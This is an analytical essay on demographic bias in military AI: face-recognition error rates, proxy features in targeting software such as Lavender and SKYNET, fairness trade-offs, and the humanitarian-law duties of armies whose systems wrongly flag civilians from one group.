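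Each group's share of the errors also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results as if the mix of people searched for matched police arrest figures. Asian men made up 7 per cent of the arrests but 27 per cent of the wrong top candidates at a threshold of 0.7, while white men made up 69 per cent of the arrests and 29 per cent of the wrong top candidates.

After the report, the ICO, the data regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The APCC, which represents police and crime commissioners, concluded that forces had used the technology "without adequate safeguards". Wilding and Boffey then reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*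 that forces had successfully lobbied to keep using the biased system because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The Home Office said it had since bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias, according to a news report on the AI Incident Database.

### Why the rates differ

NIST attributes unequal false matches mainly to how developers train the software. If the training photos include few people from a group, the network learns less about what distinguishes their faces and gives strangers from that group similar templates. Developers may also not have trained the software to make false matches equally rare in every group. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which supports the first explanation and indicates that East Asian faces are not inherently hard to tell apart.

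Poor photos cause many missed matches. A camera may underexpose dark skin or photograph a tall person's face from too low an angle. But NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false matches occur even with perfect portraits, because they come mostly from resemblance between faces. Better cameras alone would therefore not close the gap in error rates between groups.

Using one threshold for everyone turns these differences into unequal treatment. A system usually can't adjust its threshold to the person in front of the camera. Developers recommend a threshold based on their own trials, and if the people in those trials differ from the people the customer searches, the customer gets more false matches than expected. NIST advises setting the threshold based on the group with the highest false match rate.

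Most false matches are between people of the same sex and from the same region. NIST illustrates the effect with an invented list of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, using software that wrongly matches 1 in 100,000 pairs of women and 1 in 10 million pairs of men. If a guard searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not on the list, about 200 women and 8 men get a false match, so women receive 96 per cent of the false matches although they are a fifth of the list.

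### Do the best algorithms solve the problem?

The industry replies that these findings describe old or poor software. British police were indeed using a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, and the company had updated the software several times since then. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in NIST's search of 12 million mugshots and had been in the top tier for fairness in false matches. Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a list of 12 million other people. Leading algorithms ranked it first with a high score when they searched with a photo from 2021, and even with one in which his head was turned 90 degrees.

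That example shows how well software finds someone who is on the list. A civilian at a checkpoint usually isn't on it, so the more important measure for him is how often the software matches him to somebody else. NIST acknowledges that some developers have reduced the differences between groups, but its guide still concludes that leading algorithms generally make more errors for some groups than for others. An army could choose one of the better algorithms, but it would still be using it in conditions that the published fairness tests don't cover.

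Drone footage is one such condition. The British laboratory's photos had about 200 pixels between the eyes. Grother showed that when a face image measures only 32 by 24 pixels in total, the software can give two different people a high similarity score. Turning the head to one side increases both false matches and misses. NIST says that poor images can widen or narrow the gap between groups, depending on the algorithm, and that nobody has fully worked out when each happens. An army therefore can't assume that a good fairness result from portraits will hold for its drone video.

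Poor light mostly makes software miss people, which harms the army more than civilians, at least at first. But officers who are missing too many suspects have a reason to lower the threshold, as British forces' complaints about the more accurate system suggest. Most of the extra false matches would then be in the groups that already had the highest false match rates.

False matches are even more likely when the list is drawn from a single population. NIST's test list of 350,000 people includes about 17,000 Eastern European men, so about 95 per cent of the comparisons for a man from that group are with people he is unlikely to resemble. On an equally long list made up only of men from his region, he would be more likely to resemble everyone he was compared with. The same software would produce about 20 times as many false matches for him, even though each comparison would be as accurate as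 before. The list would probably also include more of his relatives, and siblings are a known cause of high scores between different people.

### Checkpoints in Gaza

On 23 November 2023, the UN's humanitarian office reported that displaced Palestinians in Gaza had to show their IDs and go through what appeared to be a facial recognition scan. The research group Forensic Architecture later identified permanent and temporary checkpoints with remotely controlled biometric cameras. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, the legal scholar Emelie Andersin writes that the cameras reportedly feed a large database of photographs and biometric data, and that soldiers collected it without people's knowledge or consent. She argues that this may violate the Geneva Conventions' ban on coercing civilians to obtain information.

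The New York Times reported in 2024 that Unit 8200 ran the facial recognition programme. It used Google Photos, a consumer app, and software from the Israeli company Corsight to pick out faces in crowds and grainy drone footage. Whistleblowers said the systems had flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants, which led to wrongful arrests and interrogations. Nobody has published how often this happened, and there is no public evidence that a false face match led to an air strike. Andersin considers that possibility only for the case where face matches feed into targeting systems such as Lavender.

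No public test measures how often any of this software mistakes one Palestinian for another. NIST's one-to-many results include no one from the Middle East. Its figures for Iraqi and Iranian men are the closest available, but they come from another company's algorithm and from good photos. The Israeli military may have done its own tests but has not released any.

Britain's National Physical Laboratory independently tested Corsight's Apollo 4 algorithm on lists of 1,800 and 18,000 people. It found no statistically significant differences between groups at thresholds of 55 and 63, according to Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*. The laboratory also examined a lower threshold of 50, but the police summary gives no result for it.

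This is a good result for Corsight, but it does not rule out differences large enough to matter in a war. The test used the same volunteers as the one on the police database, about 100 of them Asian and 110 Black. If none of 100 people causes a false match, the true share for the group could still be as high as 3 per cent, or 30,000 false matches for every million people who pass the cameras. The test also provides little evidence about Gazans, because the volunteers' Asian category was mainly for people of Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi background.

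Who is harmed by a mistake depends on the direction of the search. At a checkpoint, a false match leads soldiers to detain the person in front of the camera. If analysts instead search a database of residents for a face from drone video, the person in danger is whoever the software wrongly names, who may be at home several kilometres away and unable to show anyone an ID. A human check helps less than one might hope. Grother notes that software is far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, especially when people are tired, rushed, untrained or looking at an unfamiliar population.

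Suppose the army in Idris's town puts the 2,580 people flagged by its scoring software on a watch list, and everyone else passes a camera once. If the facial recognition software wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different people, about 250 of the other 97,420 people will match someone on the list. If the true rate for this population is one in 100,000, and the developer missed this because it never tested the software on people like them, the number will be about 2,500. The army could raise the match threshold, but without a test on local people it wouldn't know how far.

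Even perfect matching would not protect the 980 civilians on that list, because a match identifies a person without showing whether he is a fighter. When the camera correctly recognises Idris, the soldier on duty may take the match as new evidence against him.

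## Proxy features: how a system selects a group it was never told about

Face-matching software works on faces, so its errors unsurprisingly vary with ancestry. The scoring software in Idris's town works on calls, contacts and movements, and its files do not record ethnicity. Yet 640 of its 980 false positives came from the market quarter, where most people belong to one minority. This can be explained by a proxy feature, which is an input that is not a group label but correlates with group membership and affects the score.

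### What counts as a proxy

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, give a formal version of this definition. A proxy must be strongly associated with the group, and it must have a causal influence on the program's output. An input has influence if changing it, while keeping all the others fixed, can change the result. An input can meet one condition without the other:

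| Kind of input | Goes with the group? | Affects the score? | Example in Idris's town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mere correlate | Yes | No | The language of the phone's menus, if the software stores it but never uses it |
| Proxy feature | Partly | Yes | Calls to fighters' numbers, if they are more common in the market quarter |
| Hidden group label | Almost perfectly | Yes | Use of the masts that serve the quarter, if nearly everyone there belongs to the minority |
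| Cause | Not necessarily | Yes | Carrying munitions for the armed group |

A cause here is conduct or a role that makes someone a lawful target, whatever demographic group they belong to. A feature can be both a cause and a proxy. If the armed group recruits mainly from the minority, carrying munitions for it will also correlate with ethnicity.

Datta and colleagues use home loans to show when an input acts as a proxy. A bank that uses postcodes to sort applicants by race is using a proxy, even if it has no data on race. If it instead favours suburban postcodes, and suburban residents are as likely to be black as white, its use of postcodes has nothing to do with race. In a third case, the bank sorts applicants by race through their postcodes but also makes offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan and would probably refuse. The offers no longer differ by race, so an outsider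 who looked only at the results would not detect the sorting.

One definition of proxy use applies to a program's code, because it has been proved that no definition based only on what a program computes, and not on how, can meet four reasonable requirements at once. The definition also covers combinations of inputs that the program forms along the way. The phone mast someone uses in the evening, the weekday on which their phone is silent and the area code of most of their calls may each reveal little, but a decision tree that combines them could pick out a minority almost perfectly.

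Real proxies are rarely perfect, so there is also a graded version. The association between a feature *X* and a group *Z* is

d(*X*, *Z*) = 1 − (H(*X*|*Z*) + H(*Z*|*X*)) / H(*X*, *Z*)

Here H(*X*|*Z*) is the uncertainty about the feature that remains once the group is known, H(*Z*|*X*) is the reverse, and H(*X*, *Z*) is the uncertainty about both together. The result is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 if the feature and the group are unrelated. Influence is the probability that the program's output for a person changes when their feature value is replaced with that of a randomly chosen person. A program has proxy use if some part of its computation reaches a chosen minimum on both measures.

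Proxy use in this sense is not automatically wrong. Datta and colleagues leave people to judge which uses are wrong, and note that American law excuses some proxies on grounds of business necessity.

### Why deleting the label does not help

Deleting ethnicity from an army's files would not ensure that a system treated groups equally, because other data usually contain the same information. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls this problem "redundant encoding" and the deletion approach "fairness through blindness". It cites an informal study of Facebook that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the preferences of his male friends, so deleting his own entry would have hidden almost nothing. Redundant encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows it exists.

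Military surveillance data contain many redundant encodings. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the computer scientist Rainer Rehak lists the data Israel holds on Gaza, including phone locations, payments, video footage, movements and family relations. If engineers deleted family relations from such a collection, the home address would often reveal them. If they also deleted the address, phone mast records would reveal it, and without those records, the person's contacts probably would.

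Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus describe the resulting dilemma in an essay in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Most data bear some trace of past bias, so researchers who want to remove it may have to choose between deleting everything and keeping biased data. When ethnic origin influences nearly all the information in a model, Kusner and Loftus see a warning sign that an algorithm may be the wrong tool. A town where ethnicity shapes where people live, whom they call and what work they do is close to that situation.

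Deleting the label also makes the system harder to check, because the army can no longer count errors by group. Dwork and colleagues propose instead that someone decide in advance which people are similar for the task at hand, and that the software be required to treat similar people similarly. They admit that obtaining this measure of similarity is one of the hardest parts of their scheme. It may be impossible for an army, which would need to know which residents are similarly likely to be fighters, the very thing it built the software to find out.

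### How proxies get in

Nobody has published both the features and the errors by group for either Lavender or SKYNET, so outsiders cannot show that a particular proxy caused a particular error. But what is known about the two systems suggests several ways proxies could have arisen.

Loose training labels are one way a system can come to select a group it was never told about. If Lavender's examples of fighters included civil defence workers, as one of Abraham's sources said, habits particular to that work would have raised a person's score. Religion can affect scores in the same way. Bode and Bhila (2024), in *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*, warn that lists of terrorist suspects are likely to carry racial and identity stereotypes, such as the assumption that devout Muslims are extreme. If analysts labelled suspects on that assumption, regular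 mosque visits would raise a person's score even though no one had entered a rule about religion.

SKYNET's analysts had no confirmed negatives, which caused a different problem. To represent innocent people, they used 100,000 random phones out of about 55 million, or roughly one in 550. A trade with 1,000 phones nationwide would have contributed about two. If people in that trade travel as couriers do, two examples are far too few for the software to learn that this pattern is normal for them. Larger trades would have been better represented, so the risk is greatest for small groups with unusual habits. Ahmad Zaidan, a reporter who interviewed al-Qaeda's leaders, may have scored high for this reason, since few people in Pakistan had a similar working life.

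Heavier surveillance of some people has a similar effect on the positive examples. Human Rights Watch describes Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank as living under constant, pervasive surveillance, but that surveillance is unlikely to cover every neighbourhood equally well. Suppose a town has a northern and a southern half, each with 50,000 residents, including 1,000 fighters. The army has more informants in the north, and has files on 150 fighters there and 50 in the south. A northerner is three times as likely as a southerner to be on file (0.3 per cent against 0.1 per cent). Software trained on those files will treat living in the north as suspicious, even though both halves have the same number of fighters.

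When a system treats contact with suspects as suspicious, suspicion spreads within a community, because people mostly call relatives, neighbours and colleagues. In a segregated town, a civilian from the same community as many fighters will have more suspicious contacts than one from another community, whatever their views of the fighters. One officer blamed most of Lavender's errors on handed-down phones. Families who can't afford new handsets presumably pass them on more often, so these errors would fall more heavily on the poor.

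Names can act as a proxy through coincidence, and Lavender reportedly confused some people with militants of the same name. Suppose an army has the names of 100 fighters from each of two communities. Ten men share each full name in the first community, and two men share each full name in the second. Matching by name alone would point to 900 innocent men in the first community and 100 in the second, even though the army used the same rule for both.

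Travel is the clearest example of a proxy feature in the SKYNET slides. The NSA looked for couriers by their regular trips and overnight journeys, but lorry drivers, traders and bus crews also travel this way for work. If one ethnic group dominates the transport trade, these features will correlate with ethnicity as well as occupation. The slides do not include the number of such workers who scored highly.

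A system's mistakes can become its new training data. Suppose that 160 of the 2,000 fighters in Idris's town live in the market quarter, and that the software flags 128 of them along with 640 of the quarter's civilians. If the army kills everyone on the list and records them all as fighters, 768 of the 2,580 fighters in its new records will have come from the quarter. That is 30 per cent, although only 8 per cent of the real fighters live there. Software retrained on these records will treat the quarter as much more dangerous than before.

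Bode and Bhila describe this kind of loop in general terms, where a system that keeps identifying people of a certain sex and appearance from one neighbourhood as threats may come to treat everyone there who fits that description as a threat. Dwork and colleagues describe a civilian equivalent, in which a lender picks minority borrowers at random instead of choosing qualified ones, which gives the whole group a bad record. There is no public report of an army retraining its software on its own strike records. But training on records that count the dead as fighters by default, as some American and Israeli records reportedly did, would start the loop.

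### A measured case from American hospitals

The best evidence that proxies have such effects in practice comes from health care, where researchers could compare a program's scores with independent facts about the people it scored. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that helps American health systems choose patients for extra care. The industry estimates that such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. The program used the previous year's insurance claims but not race, and patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration.

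The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to receive the same score. In a simulation without this gap, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The fault arose because the developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs but trained the program to predict costs. Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients because they received less treatment. As Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* explains, the program predicted costs well, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. A check against costs would therefore have found nothing wrong. The researchers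 found the bias because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results.

After the researchers reported the finding, the manufacturer confirmed it on a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a prediction target that combined predicted costs with the number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original study covered a single algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's check partly addresses this objection, but only for its own product.

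The study can't show how large the bias in a military system would be, but the same fault could occur there. Software trained on an army's files predicts who is likely to be on file, which is a stand-in for being a fighter, just as cost was a stand-in for illness. Black patients had received less treatment, so they got lower scores and less help, whereas a community under closer surveillance gets higher scores and faces more danger. The army also has no equivalent of the hospital's laboratory results, because its other evidence about who is a fighter often comes from the same surveillance.

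When the target is flawed, giving the software more inputs can make it worse. In the town with a northern and a southern half, knowing where someone lives helps the software predict who is on file but gives no information about who is a fighter. If no other input revealed the district, removing it would make the software fairer but make it look less accurate in the army's tests. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the hospital case to study which inputs to include.

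### Two groups and one feature

An example shows how large the effect of a single proxy can be. Groups A and B have 100,000 civilians each. The software uses a phone-contact feature, such as having recently called a number on the army's list. In A, 20 per cent of civilians have this feature, because many of the listed numbers belong to people who live among them. In B, 2 per cent do. In both groups, the software flags 5 per cent of the civilians who have the feature and none of those who don't. It also flags 500 militants in A and 50 in B.

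| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Civilians with the feature | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Civilians flagged | 1,000 | 100 |
| Civilian false positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Militants flagged | 500 | 50 |
| Everyone flagged | 1,500 | 150 |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |

A civilian in group A is ten times as likely as a civilian in group B to be flagged, although the software has no entry for group membership and applies the same rule to everyone with the feature.

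Suppose analysts now check 330 of the 1,650 flagged people, chosen at random. They will find about 300 people from A, of whom 100 are militants, and 30 from B, of whom 10 are militants. They may well decide that the software is bad, since two out of three flags are wrong, but the error rate will look the same for both groups. To see the tenfold gap, they would have to divide the number of civilians flagged in each group by all the civilians in that group, most of whom are not on the list.

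Datta and colleagues' graded measure could also miss this proxy. The association between the feature and the group is only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, because most people in A don't have the feature either. If 5 per cent of people meet the software's other conditions for a flag, regardless of their contacts, the feature's influence is about 1 per cent. An engineer could easily set the minimum for concern above both figures. The influence is low because the software flags few people, but a flag is no less serious for those people.

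### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

The same disagreement between two measures arose over COMPAS, a program that estimates whether criminal defendants in the United States will reoffend. ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that its high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how both could be right. For any group, the false positive rate is

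FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

where *p* is the base rate, PPV is the precision and FNR is the share of true cases that the program misses. If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, their false positive rates and miss rates can't both be equal.

In the Florida data that Chouldechova used, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If precision and miss rates were the same for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders, which widened the gap.

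But the formula depends on a correct base rate. Tools that predict reoffending usually count a new arrest as reoffending, so if the police arrest one group more readily, its base rate will look higher than it is. An army that uses its own files to estimate the number of fighters in a community has the same problem.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores, without any threshold. They considered three conditions:

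- Among people given a probability of, say, 30 per cent, 30 per cent really are positive cases, in each group separately.
- People who are not positive cases have the same average score in both groups.
- People who are positive cases have the same average score in both groups.

A scoring rule can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. It can approximately meet them only if one of these is nearly true. This applies to human judges as well as software, and to rules that never use the group label. A score that meets all three conditions can still be useless. If the base rates are equal, an army could meet them by giving every resident the same score.

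The theorem doesn't show which condition an army should give up. In strikes, the second condition matters most to civilians because it concerns how suspicious innocent people look. But equality on its own is a poor goal. An army could equalise the civilian false positive rates in the example by flagging 900 more civilians in B, which would help nobody in A. Flagging fewer people in A would protect civilians there, but the software would probably miss more militants.

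### When the features are real evidence

An officer could object that the gap reflects real evidence. Militants do call other militants, and in the example one flagged person in three is a militant, compared with at most a few in a hundred among all residents. A flag is equally reliable in A and B. If the army demanded stronger evidence in A, it would be treating people differently because of their group.

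This is a serious argument, and Chouldechova's formula shows how much of the gap it can explain. The example gives the number of militants the software flagged but not how many there are. All three situations in this table would produce exactly the same list of 1,650 people:

| Militants in A | Militants in B | Share found in A | Share found in B | Gap due to different base rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
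| 1,000 | 100 | 50% | 50% | Tenfold (all of it) |
| 1,000 | 250 | 50% | 20% | Fourfold |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 5% | None |

If A has ten times as many militants as B, that difference explains the whole tenfold gap in risk to civilians, and any software with the same precision that found half the militants in each group would produce the same gap. If each group has 1,000 militants, the base rates justify none of the gap. The software finds half the militants in A because the army knows many numbers there, but misses 950 of those in B. Civilians in A are then at ten times the risk because the army knows less about B.

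The army can't tell from the list which situation it is in. It can't tell from its files either if they come from the same uneven surveillance. It would need an independent count of militants in each group, for example from captured membership records.

Even a real difference in base rates does not show that a particular feature is evidence against a particular person. Suppose A has 1,000 militants and B has 100, and 20 per cent of both militants and civilians in A have the feature, compared with 2 per cent of both in B. Across the two groups, 18 per cent of militants (202 of 1,100) and 11 per cent of civilians have it, so it looks like a useful sign. But it adds nothing for someone who already knows which group a person belongs to. Militants have it more often only because most of them are in A, where it is more common. An army that used it would be counting membership of A as evidence of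 being a fighter. To notice this, its engineers would have to compare militants with civilians within each group, which they couldn't do if they had deleted the group label.

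## When unequal error amounts to targeting a group

Suppose the army in Idris's town counts its errors by district and learns that its software wrongly flags 8 per cent of civilians in the market quarter and less than 0.4 per cent elsewhere. This is de facto group targeting, whatever the officers do next. Whether the officers have wronged the minority as a group depends on what they wanted, what they counted as evidence and what they knew.

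### Four ways to harm a group

| | What the attacker does | Example in Idris's town |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Attacks people because they belong to the group | Officers bomb the market quarter to drive the minority out |
| Criterion | Treats membership of the group as evidence that someone is a fighter | Officers add 20 points to the score of anyone from the minority |
| Acceptance | Knows that the errors fall on the group and carries on | Officers read the figures by district and change nothing |
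| Unawareness | Harms the group more than others without knowing it | Nobody ever counts the errors by district |

The same attack can fit more than one category. At Srebrenica in 1995, Bosnian Serb forces used sex and age to separate about 8,000 men and boys from the other residents as "fighting age males", then executed them whether or not they had fought. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that this was genocide, which requires an intent to destroy a people, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How Gender Influences the Operation of the Principle of Distinction in Sudan*.

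An army can also use a criterion that nobody chose. Wolf imagines software trained on data in which most fighters belong to one ethnic group and most civilians to another. The software may learn to treat the first group's appearance and dress as signs of a fighter. If the army then uses it in a place where the civilians also belong to that group, it will flag many of them. The officers are unaware of this until someone tells them, but if they keep using the software after that, they have accepted it.

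### Sex as evidence

Sex is the best-documented criterion. Ní Aoláin (2026), in *Gender (re)balancing*, argues that many men are denied the protection of civilian status because they are male, of a certain age and living in contested territory. Stern's London School of Economics thesis, *The Principle of Distinction*, traces the problem to the drafters of the rules on who may be attacked, who pictured men as the fighters even though the rules are presented as neutral between the sexes. The Australian Institute of International Affairs argues that, in the war in Sudan, people tend to think of a civilian as a woman and so fail to see the killing of unarmed men as an attack on civilians.

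If an armed group has no women fighters, as Abraham's sources said of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, sex is strong evidence that a woman is not a fighter but weak evidence that a man is one. Suppose that half of the 100,000 adults in Idris's town are men and that all 2,000 fighters are men. Learning that someone is a woman lowers the probability that they are a fighter from 2 per cent to zero, while learning that someone is a man raises it only to 4 per cent. An officer could therefore use sex to remove women from a target list, as reportedly happened with Lavender's junior targets, but being male is almost no reason to leave someone on it.

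The filter gives women a protection that civilian men lack. This difference is well justified if the armed group has no women, but it becomes hard to defend when being male replaces evidence about what a man has done. *Beyond the Literature* (Dvaladze, Kamunde, Rishmawi and colleagues, 2024) discusses George Dvaladze's book on discrimination in war. Dvaladze concludes that attacking people because of prejudice, without verified information about their status, function or conduct, violates the ban on discrimination as well as the ordinary targeting rules. Mona Rishmawi, one of the discussants, agrees and applies this to armies that treat every man of military age in a suspicious area as a target.

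### The argument about acceptance

Most people would condemn an army that attacks a group on purpose or treats ethnicity as evidence of guilt. Knowingly accepting unequal errors is harder to judge, because the officers would be glad if the errors disappeared. The argument that it is nevertheless group targeting in effect has four premises:

1. The system wrongly flags civilians of one group far more often than other civilians.
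2. The people who use it know this, or should know it.
3. A feasible check or alternative would reduce these errors.
4. They go on using the system without it.

The conclusion is that the officers treat wrongly killing a civilian from this group as less serious than wrongly killing anyone else. This assumes that people who expose a group to avoidable danger are responsible for that danger even if they did not want it. One way to test a particular army is to imagine the same 640 wrong flags in a district where its allies live. If the officers would have fixed the software within a week there, the identity of the actual victims helps to explain why they didn't.

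Armies knowingly cause civilian deaths in many lawful attacks, which the law permits if the expected deaths are not excessive compared with the military advantage. But that rule covers bystanders, such as Idris's sister when a bomb hits the house. The army is aiming at Idris himself, and no military advantage can make a civilian a lawful target. Supporters of the software therefore cannot treat the 640 as collateral damage and have to dispute one of the premises.

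Armed groups often recruit mainly from one community, so even good software will wrongly flag more civilians from that community. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, allow for this by suggesting that "bias" should mean skewed performance that leads to "unjustifiably different behaviours". Similarly, unequal error amounts to targeting a group only if the gap is larger than the difference in the number of fighters can explain.

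The objection fails in Idris's town. Outside the market quarter, the software flags 340 civilians and 1,472 fighters, or more than four fighters for each civilian. It flags 640 civilians in the quarter. At the same ratio, it would also flag about 2,770 fighters there, but the whole town has only 2,000. The quarter has 160, and the software flags 128 of them. The objection could succeed elsewhere, but the example of groups A and B showed that an army can't tell from its own files whether it does.

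A civilian's death does not by itself prove wrongdoing under the law. *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability* (Corn, 2024) points out that war crimes committed in attacks are almost always defined by the attacker's conduct, not the result. The officer who orders the strike on Idris may sincerely but mistakenly believe that Idris is a fighter, and the file may support that belief.

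Not knowing who is a civilian can excuse a single strike, but not the decision to keep using the software. A commander who has read the figures knows that five out of six people flagged in the market quarter are civilians, even if he doesn't know which five. It is less clear what an army should know if it has never counted how many civilians it wrongly flags. An army that deletes ethnicity and district from its records can truthfully say that it was unaware of the unequal errors, but it is to blame for being unaware. Ignorance is a better excuse in the first weeks of a war than after the army's own officers have reported that firefighters or phone repairers were wrongly flagged.

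Fighters who live among civilians and wear no uniform make errors more likely, and Wolf notes that many hide this way deliberately. An army cannot escape its duties to civilians by blaming the enemy, because Article 51(8) of Additional Protocol I keeps those duties in force even when the enemy violates the law. Some checks also remain feasible when fighters hide. For example, an analyst can still find out that Idris repairs phones.

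Twenty analysts spending an hour on each of the 768 people flagged in the quarter could finish within a week. If they cleared 480 of the 640 civilians and mistakenly cleared 13 of the 128 fighters, the civilian false positive rate in the quarter would fall from 8 to 2 per cent. That is still five times the rate in the rest of the town, so the army would have more to do, but it could no longer claim that it had no way to reduce the rate.

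The hardest objection to answer is that a slower method may kill more people, and sometimes it is right. Careful checks take time, and fighters who stay free in the meantime may kill soldiers and civilians. If the real alternative to the software is shelling the quarter, the software is better. Wolf adds that software doesn't necessarily make more mistakes than people.

But the fourth premise compares the software alone with the software plus a check, so the supporters would have to show that the check leads to more deaths than it prevents. An army under fire with minutes to decide might be able to show this, but an army working through a list of men asleep at home usually could not. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) rejects urgency as an excuse when the attacker created it, because choosing to work fast does not remove the duty to take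 precautions.

The argument therefore holds in Idris's town, but it shows only that the officers are responsible for an avoidable danger to the minority, even though they wished it no harm.

### What an attacker owes civilians

The law of war leads to a similar result, mostly without mentioning groups. The principle of distinction requires armies to direct attacks only at military targets. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I also requires them to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, and requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible" to verify that its targets are not civilians.

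Wolf reads the treaty as calling a measure "feasible" if its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage, such as delay, extra staff or missed fighters. The term does not cover every possible measure. He argues that the duty applies at every stage, from choosing the software and its features to setting the threshold and locating the person. The first precaution is to find out how often the system is wrong, since nobody can weigh a measure without knowing that. Halving the errors helps far more if two flags in ten are wrong than if one in a hundred is. By this reasoning, the hour-long check is much easier to justify in the market quarter, where 83 per cent of flags are wrong, than in the rest of the town, where 19 per cent are.

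SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025) applies these duties to unequal error. Some experts think the law leaves armies wide discretion over the features they look for, while others think very general profiles are hard to reconcile with the duty to judge each target individually. SIPRI concludes that any such discretion does not cover an unreasonable criterion that causes foreseeable, systematic errors. It also finds that an army can violate the duty of precaution through negligence, so the law can apply to unequal errors that an army carelessly failed to notice as well as those it accepted.

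The duty may begin long before an attack. A SIPRI report says it arguably covers the choice of training data, so relying only on Western media could be a violation. In a blog post about the report, Bruun and Bo give the example of software that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of an enemy fighter, although migrant workers commonly use them. They suggest that reducing such bias may be a legal obligation and not just good practice.

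### The ban on discrimination

The law of war also prohibits "adverse distinction", which the ICRC describes as unfavourable treatment of prisoners, civilians or people out of the fight because of race, gender, nationality, religion, political opinion or similar criteria. The rule clearly protects people whom an army holds, but lawyers disagree about whether it also limits whom an army may attack.

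SIPRI borrows its test for discrimination from human rights law. A distinction is unlawful if it treats people worse than others in a relevantly similar situation, on the basis of an identifiable characteristic, without an objective and reasonable justification. Discrimination can be direct, as when a camp denies food to some prisoners because of their sexual orientation, or indirect, as when a camp serves everyone the same meal although some prisoners' religion forbids them to eat it.

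Any discrimination in Idris's town would be indirect, because the software applies the same threshold to everyone. The civilians of the market quarter are worse off than other civilians, although all of them are in the same legal position. The ground of discrimination would be ethnicity, which the software picks up through district and phone contacts. Whether the difference in treatment has a reasonable justification depends largely on the third premise of the argument, since an army can hardly justify errors that a week's work would have prevented.

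The experts in *Beyond the Literature* disagree about how much a finding of discrimination would add. Nelly Kamunde believes that an army can discriminate through the way it fights, and treats this as a second violation in addition to the unlawful attack. Alexander Breitegger of the ICRC says that the question is still under examination and that such a violation would be hard to prove. Showing that an army accepted more incidental deaths among one group would require comparing similar attacks, including the military advantage expected from each, and that information is rarely available.

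Software reduces this difficulty for wrong flags. It scores thousands of people by the same method and can keep a record of every score. The comparison also doesn't have to account for military advantage, because deliberately attacking a civilian is never lawful. A court would still need access to the records and reliable evidence of who was a civilian.

According to SIPRI, states arguably already have to prevent discriminatory effects, because the duties of constant care and precaution protect all civilians. On this view, the ban would matter mainly because it names the wrong and draws attention to a pattern that investigators miss when they examine one strike at a time. Breitegger gives examples of people such a pattern could affect. A deaf man may not respond to a shouted order, and soldiers may think a blind man unfolding his white cane is drawing a weapon. If soldiers killed either man,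 his death might look like an isolated misunderstanding.

### Can a score verify a target?

An army could claim that a high classifier score counts as verification, since on Wolf's account even a uniform only makes it probable that someone is a fighter. The legal question is then what probability is high enough. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, describe a tendency to reduce such questions to a single threshold of certainty.

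SIPRI objects that a system's output is only a statistical correlation and cannot replace a person's judgement of the context. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides verification into four tasks. In Idris's case, the army has to gather information about him, assess whether it is reliable, decide whether the facts make him a lawful target, and confirm that the man it is about to attack is the man in the file. Sari is writing about weapons that choose targets themselves, but he interprets the duty to verify as applying to the actual person attacked, not to a category. If he is right, it isn't enough that most people with Idris's score are fighters.

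In practice the two positions are closer than they sound. A statistic can be good evidence about one person only if it comes from people like him. In Idris's town, 62 per cent of flagged people are fighters, but the figure is 17 per cent in his district, the market quarter, and 81 per cent in the rest of the town. An officer who relies on the town average will think that Idris is probably a fighter, although the army's own figures show that someone flagged in his district is probably a civilian. A 17 per cent chance that he is a fighter is too low to meet any level of certainty the law might require.

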